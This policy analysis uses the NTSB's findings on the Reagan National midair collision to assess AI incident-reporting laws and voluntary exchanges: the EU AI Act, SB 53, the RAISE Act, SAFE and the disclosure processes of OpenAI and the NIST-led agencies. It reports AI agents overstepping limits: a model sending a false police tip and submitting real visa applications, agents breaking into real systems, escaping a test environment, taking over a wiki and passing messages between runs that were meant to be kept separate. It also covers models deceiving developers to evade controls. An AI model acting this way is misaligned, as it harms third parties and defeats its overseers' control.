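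Within weeks of the accident, investigators had counted earlier close approaches. Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial aircraft and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, during a period with 944,179 take-offs and landings (NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington* (2025)). In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The final report gives those 85 cases as 0.004% of operations, but the correct figure from its own counts is 0.009%, or about one in 11,000.

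Most of the 15,214 cases were probably not near misses. Pilots may legally pass close to another aircraft if they have it in sight and agree to stay clear, and the radar data do not show which cases involved such an agreement. The 85 closest cases are harder to excuse. Several other records also contained warnings.

| Record | Close approaches near the airport | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to their airlines | 85 reports, February 2020 to October 2024 (a coincidence, not the 85 above) | Each airline for its own, ASIAS |
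| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 reports, March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Airliners' flight recorders | 78 commands to climb or descend because of a helicopter, 2021 to 2024 | Each airline for its own, ASIAS |
| FAA radar data screened for risk | The 15,214 approaches | FAA, ASIAS |
| FAA radar data on flight paths | 348 within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA |
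| Army near-miss reports | None, October 2019 to February 2025 | Army |

ASIAS had started a study of midair collisions in 2008 and had identified some risk near two bridges farther from the airport. But its main evidence was the commands to climb or descend that an airliner's collision-avoidance system gives its pilots, and the system suppresses these below 900 feet on descent. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. An earlier, milder warning does sound at low altitude, but about half the airliners using the airport did not record it. Reagan National did not stand out in the data, with 13.9 commands per 10,000 flights against a national average of 21.7, which ranked it 114th of 257 airports. Adding more airlines to the pool would not have corrected this, because the commands are suppressed at low altitude on all of their aircraft.

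The radar data had no such gap, and the FAA owned them, so it could analyse them without any airline's consent. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) explains why the agency did not see the danger. ASIAS had access to a radar-based measure of how close aircraft came to each other, but nobody there was actively monitoring it. The FAA's air traffic organisation had not used its flight-path data for this purpose at all. A separate automated system flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed these individually, mostly to check whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near midair collision, though pilots and controllers had meanwhile reported several.

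The parties also reviewed their own data separately. PSA saw its own warnings and the ASIAS averages, which arrived three to six months late, but not the radar measurements. The Army did not take part in ASIAS and did not collect flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes. An Army official testified that the Pentagon required such a programme but had declined to fund it. So the Army did not know that about half the helicopter flights on the relevant stretch of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Its pilots told investigators that they felt free to raise concerns, but they had reported no near misses around the airport, so a culture without punishment evidently isn't enough to produce reports.

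Most helicopter operators did not know they were setting off warnings in airliners. When investigators told one operator, it changed its procedures. This is fairly good evidence that notifying operators would have helped, at least with some of them.

After a near-collision in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4, and they repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled getting no explanation of why the FAA didn't adopt it. The group also asked the FAA to mark the risky places as "hotspots" on pilots' charts, but the agency refused because hotspots are "associated with ground or surface movement". FAA rules required annual reviews of the helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce records of any for this area.

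The NTSB's finding on probable cause includes the placement of the route, the failure to review the available data and the failure to act on recommendations. The decisive warning is easier to pick out after an accident, and an analyst watching 257 airports would have had many others to consider. But hindsight is less of a factor here, because controllers had identified the location more than a decade earlier. Better sharing might have alerted the Army, but the FAA already had the data and the power to move the route. It removed that section of Route 4 from its charts within seven weeks of the accident.

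The investigators also found that there was no agreed definition of a close approach. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that early estimates of the number of close approaches conflicted, and that the board had to form a group to reconcile them. The board has recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition, publish a database of encounters that meet it, and promptly notify everyone involved in one. Delay makes notification much harder. When analysts later reviewed 366 collision-avoidance commands recorded near the airport between April 2023 and March 2025, they could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123.

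## Reporting laws and voluntary exchanges for AI incidents

AI incident laws require companies to report a short list of serious events to a government office, usually within days. Most don't offer the legal protection that pilots get for reporting voluntarily to NASA. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted a reporting duty for general-purpose AI. China's rule requires companies to report illegal content. California and New York have since passed laws, and AI companies have set up or proposed several voluntary exchanges.

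### The EU's AI Act

The Act places most of its duties on an AI system's "provider", the company that markets the system under its own name and either developed it (the usual case) or had it developed.

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly led to one of the harms below. Sidhu and colleagues give the time limits for reporting.

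| Harm | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health | 15 days |
| Breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The limits run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident. The company needs only a reasonable likelihood that its system was responsible, not proof, and it can send an incomplete report first. The two-day limit also covers a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

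A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the duty to report. In principle, the provider is well placed to collect reports of failures, because it hears from every deployer of its system. But deployers only have to pass on incidents they have recognised as serious.

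Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. A provider that does this well would know roughly how often its customers use the system and how often it fails. But Article 73 does not require the provider to include those figures with an incident report.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The article doesn't set a deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, uses the same limits of 2, 10 and 15 days and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

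In July 2026 an amending law, the Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It is unclear whether Article 73 was postponed too. The Commission's original proposal postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, however, so until the definition takes effect a provider could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report. The Commission's guidelines on Article 73, issued in draft in September 2025, will therefore have little effect before late 2027. Article 55 has applied since August 2025.

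### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
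- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.

Only the last kind can be reportable before anyone is harmed. The law requires only developers to report, so a hospital or bank that runs a frontier model does not have to, although members of the public can also send reports to the state. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now includes procedures for identifying critical safety incidents and reporting them externally.

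New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier version covered only events tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version adopts California's definition of an incident instead. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the law in December 2025, she said companies would have 72 hours to report an incident. A company subject to both states' laws will probably follow New York's deadline.

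### What the reports can support

| Rule | Near misses | Exposure data | Consolidation of reports about one fault | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | No | Not in the report, though Article 72 monitoring could supply it | National authorities notify the Commission, but nobody has to merge reports | Not required |
| EU, Article 55 | No | No | The AI Office receives them all, but does not have to merge them | Not required |
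| California, SB 53 | Only the deception described above | No | One state office receives them all, but does not have to merge them | Annual anonymised summary |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | No | As in California | Annual state report |

A regulator that receives one of these reports can investigate the event and order a fix. But it can't tell whether the system fails more often than a rival's or more often than it did last year, because no rule in the table requires the company to report how much people used the system.

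The narrow definitions also leave very few reports to analyse. Suppose a system causes five serious harms in an ordinary year and the regulator hears of half of them, so it expects 2.5 reports. If it investigates whenever it receives six or more reports in a year, it has about a 4% chance of a false alarm in an ordinary year and only a 38% chance of noticing a year in which the failure rate doubles.

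Reporting near misses would make the doubling much easier to detect. Suppose there are twenty near misses for every serious harm and companies report only a tenth of the near misses. The regulator would then expect 12.5 reports in an ordinary year and 25 after the doubling. With a threshold of 20 reports, the chance of a false alarm is about 3% and the chance of detecting the doubling is 87%. But reports would also double if twice as many people used the system, so near misses can't replace exposure data.

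Time limits don't make companies detect incidents sooner either. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police found out in early October. A company can meet a 15-day limit that starts on discovery and still report an incident more than two months after it happened.

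California's definition would probably not have covered the break-ins during the laboratories' hacking tests in 2026 either. The break-ins injured nobody, and the deception clause would apply only if the agents had deceived their own developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. They were among the most informative AI failures of the year, and the public learned of them mainly because companies chose to disclose them.

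### One system and one event

The laws are also poorly suited to faults that many deployers share. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, in "a single incident". If a fault in a shared model contributed to one death at each of 60 deployers over a year, it isn't obvious that the deaths would count as a single incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem.

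The EU's rules have a different weakness. If the system is high-risk, all 60 deaths are reportable, but each report goes to the authority of the country where the death occurred, so fifteen countries might receive four reports each. The Commission is told about all 60 deaths and could notice the pattern if the reports identify the model and its exact version in the same way.

Smaller harms may never be reported, because the duty to report starts only after somebody notices the harm, and noticing it may require pooling data from many deployers. If twenty banks use a credit model that wrongly rejects some applicants, each bank may see a few complaints that look like ordinary disputes. A breach of fundamental rights is reportable, but a bank might recognise one only after comparing its rejections with those of the other nineteen.

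There are still good reasons to keep the duties narrow, including the burden on companies. A system that runs a billion tasks a year and fails on one in a thousand has a million failures. At half an hour per report, reporting every failure would take 500,000 hours, the full-time work of about 250 people. Regulators would then have to find the few important reports among the million, and companies afraid of fines might send even more, in case a trivial event later turned out to matter.

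The other reason is confidentiality. A useful report describes what failed, which safeguards fell short and what the engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that this information would be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A wider reporting duty requires a company to create more of these documents and gives it a stronger incentive to write them vaguely.

These objections apply to long reports about individual failures, but much less to totals. A developer could send full reports on grave events and, every quarter, a short table with the number of tasks and failures for each model version and type of task. The table would take little work once the developer had agreed on definitions and was sampling its output, and its task counts would supply the missing denominator for failure rates. The federal crash order for robotaxis already treats severe and minor crashes differently,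 although it too lacks a denominator because it leaves out mileage.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, pesticides, rail and dams, to find out what a reporting system for AI could copy. They describe a reporting system by seven design choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning how to prevent failures, or holding someone accountable for them |
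| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, outside parties, companies, employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security |
| How far the danger has gone | A hazard in the system, exposure to that hazard, a near miss, harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

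The choice of purpose affects most of the other choices. People report their own mistakes more readily to someone who can't punish them, but accountability requires a recipient with the power to act. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursued both aims, and suggest building several systems with one purpose each. SB 53 is mainly an accountability system, because the state can fine a developer that breaks it. It shouldn't be faulted for not producing candid near-miss reports like those pilots send to NASA, but another system would have to collect them.

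Wei and Heim also provide evidence on who should report. One study estimated that the US aviation regulator's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff filed 7% of all the reports and added information to another 7% that others had filed. The regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. This suggests creating separate AI reporting channels for developers, deployers' staff and people affected by a system's decisions, whereas most of the laws above rely on the developer to report.

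Even people willing to report a problem with a shared model may not know where to send the report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) describes flaws that affect everyone but are reported to only one company. It presents FLARE-AI, an open-source tool meant to send a single report to every organisation concerned. Forty-nine experts from 32 organisations helped design it, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports at the demonstration stage. The tool deals with flaws, which can exist before anything goes wrong, so it complements incident reporting rather than replacing it.

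### The Frontier Model Forum

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a voluntary agreement that lets signatories share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. Its *Progress Update* lists the priorities as risks to public safety and security, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats.

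This is useful if one developer finds an attack that would work on its rivals' models. It covers little of what deployers see, such as a rise in wrong answers after an update. Deployers are not the intended members, and most of their failures don't involve weapons or hacking.

In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that policymakers should not confuse this kind of exchange with reporting after a specific event. Sharing is continuous and goes both ways, so it depends on trust, and members will withhold information if they fear the consequences. The Forum's members have an interest in keeping regulators out of their exchange, but the argument is consistent with what Wei and Heim found in other industries. It is a weaker argument against a reporting duty alongside the exchange, and the Forum accepts that the two can operate in parallel.

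### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On August 4, 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 100 organisations, published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the plan, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). SAFE would confidentially collect reports of incidents and near misses, warn the organisations affected, and look for recurring failures.

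Members would have to report an AI system that accessed or exploited someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a real target after its operator suspected it was not authorised. They would also report some near misses and preserve prompts and records of the agent's steps, tool use, permissions and credentials. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives most of the deadlines, and Cybersecurity Dive adds the one for customers.

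| Who hears | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Customers whose data may have been exposed | 72 hours |
| SAFE, in confidence | 4 business days |
| The public, in a preliminary report where appropriate | 30 days |
| Follow-up on repairs | 90 days |

The draft also provides that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that a mistaken belief that an environment was simulated is no excuse. These provisions would clearly cover the incidents involving Irregular, the contractor whose misconfigured tests led several laboratories' agents into real systems. SAFE wouldn't have made anyone notice the incidents sooner, but it might have led to earlier disclosure of some of them. Google learned of its case in late July and disclosed it on September 18, and a 30-day limit would have required disclosure by late August. However, the draft allows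 delays for security, legal and investigative reasons.

An Nvidia executive told Axios that SAFE is modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system, with the software around an agent serving as the flight recorder. The comparison works well for evidence, because logs of an agent's actions are much more informative than a company's own summary. But companies have less incentive to report to SAFE. *Flight recorders without immunity*, TinyFish's commentary on the draft, points out that SAFE, unlike NASA's system, offers no legal protection to a company that discloses something damaging. A consortium can promise confidentiality but cannot waive penalties, which only the government can do.

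Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that companies want to share. He may be right, since cybersecurity firms exchange information about attacks. But an attack by outsiders embarrasses a company less than its own agent breaking into someone else's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when it published the draft. Without them, SAFE would miss many of the incidents that prompted it, unless the victims reported them.

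The alliance has since moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. SAFE was still a proposal in September 2026, according to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), so its deadlines are only plans.

### OpenAI's disclosure process

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour by its models, meaning behaviour that people had not intended, and a procedure for reporting future cases. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the procedure as voluntary. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment staff decide what to do with it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes three tracks for publication. OpenAI will publish a case that is ready within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation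 within twelve. Larger investigations, especially those involving other companies, can take longer.

OpenAI said its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" because it often waited until it had several cases to put in one report. It now intends to publish before it has fully explained or fixed a problem (The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes the statement at length). This helps other developers, who can look for the same behaviour in their own models without waiting for a complete account. In one of the six cases, agents used an internal software repository as a message board between training runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and other developers may well have a similar repository.

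The reports can't show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI says they describe individual cases and are not a comprehensive list, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). The company also decides which cases to publish. Earlier in September, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials knew but did not disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

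That second reason makes sense if the aim is to tell people about new kinds of failure, but an analyst counting failures needs to know about repeats too. OpenAI could keep publishing only the interesting cases in detail and add a running total of the others, along with the number of runs it had checked. It says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government (The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*).

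### The White House demand

In early October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, which was supposed to fill in a practice form, had instead submitted incomplete visa applications on the State Department's real website 20 times since May. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) broke the story.

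The demand seems to be political pressure without a legal duty behind it, so the word "mandate" overstates its legal force. The task force called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but the coverage relayed in UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions no compliance checks or sanctions. A week later, the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, was still considering mandatory reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are not due until February 2027. An executive order in June had also relied on voluntary cooperation, and WKNO's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) noted then that any regulation would have to come from Congress. Companies that want government contracts or goodwill may still comply with the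 demand.

In mid-October NIST issued a more useful document with the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It sets out voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train or evaluate advanced agents. Hoefer describes their central idea, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. It doesn't count if an outsider's hidden instructions were the primary cause, because that is an attack on the system.

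The practices also define near misses and set up channels for sharing both kinds of event with the three agencies. They call for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agent did and a root cause analysis. These requirements are close to the log of test conditions that could have exposed Irregular's error, and are much broader than California's definition. But the practices apply to training and evaluation, so they don't cover failures in ordinary use, such as at a bank or hospital.

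### What rivals may tell each other

Competition law forbids rivals from coordinating on matters such as prices and output. Exchanging sensitive business information can break the law by making such coordination easier, but sharing a warning about a software flaw carries little legal risk. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns.

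Exposure data are more sensitive, because the number of tasks each developer runs, by industry and by month, is close to a list of market shares. A former US policy on surveys of hospital prices and wages shows what worries regulators. The antitrust agencies would not normally challenge such a survey if an outside party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five hospitals contributed to each figure, and no hospital accounted for more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew that assurance in 2023. Even if it still applied, a pool of AI developers might not qualify, because one company could easily account for more than a quarter of all use.

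The practical solution is for an intermediary to collect the usage figures and return only failure rates, as MITRE does with airlines' data. Joint decisions need more care than sharing facts. Four laboratories can probably tell one another that a contractor's test environment is online, but agreeing to stop hiring that contractor could look like a boycott.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers US companies some firmer protection. It exempts their exchanges of "cyber threat indicators" with each other from antitrust law and shields them from lawsuits over the sharing. The flaw that let OpenAI's agents out of their test environment would probably count as an indicator, but a medical model's growing number of missed bleeds would not. The Act also covers only the sharing itself, so a developer can still be liable if its agent has damaged another company's systems.

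Even this protection is unreliable, because the Act lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it that November for only a few months. A company that wants the protection has to check that the Act is in force on the day it shares information.

### Measured against airline pooling

Pooling data across airlines worked, to the extent that it did, because a non-competitor held the data, contributors had some protection from punishment, and flight recorders provided both the events and the number of flights. None of the AI exchanges meets all three conditions.

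| | Outside body holds the data | Protection from punishment | Exposure data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | The developers' own association | No power to grant it | Not part of the agreement's stated scope |
| SAFE, as proposed | Yes | None | Not among the records members would preserve |
| OpenAI's process | No | None | No |
| Federal channels | Yes, three agencies | No promise in the October demand | Not part of the demand |

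Exposure is the easiest gap to fill, since developers already count how much people use their models. Protecting those who report is harder. NIST, which doesn't regulate AI developers, could collect reports as NASA does for pilots, under a rule that they can't be used to punish honest mistakes. But Clayton has said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and pilots would not report to the aviation regulator in 1975 because it had that enforcement role.
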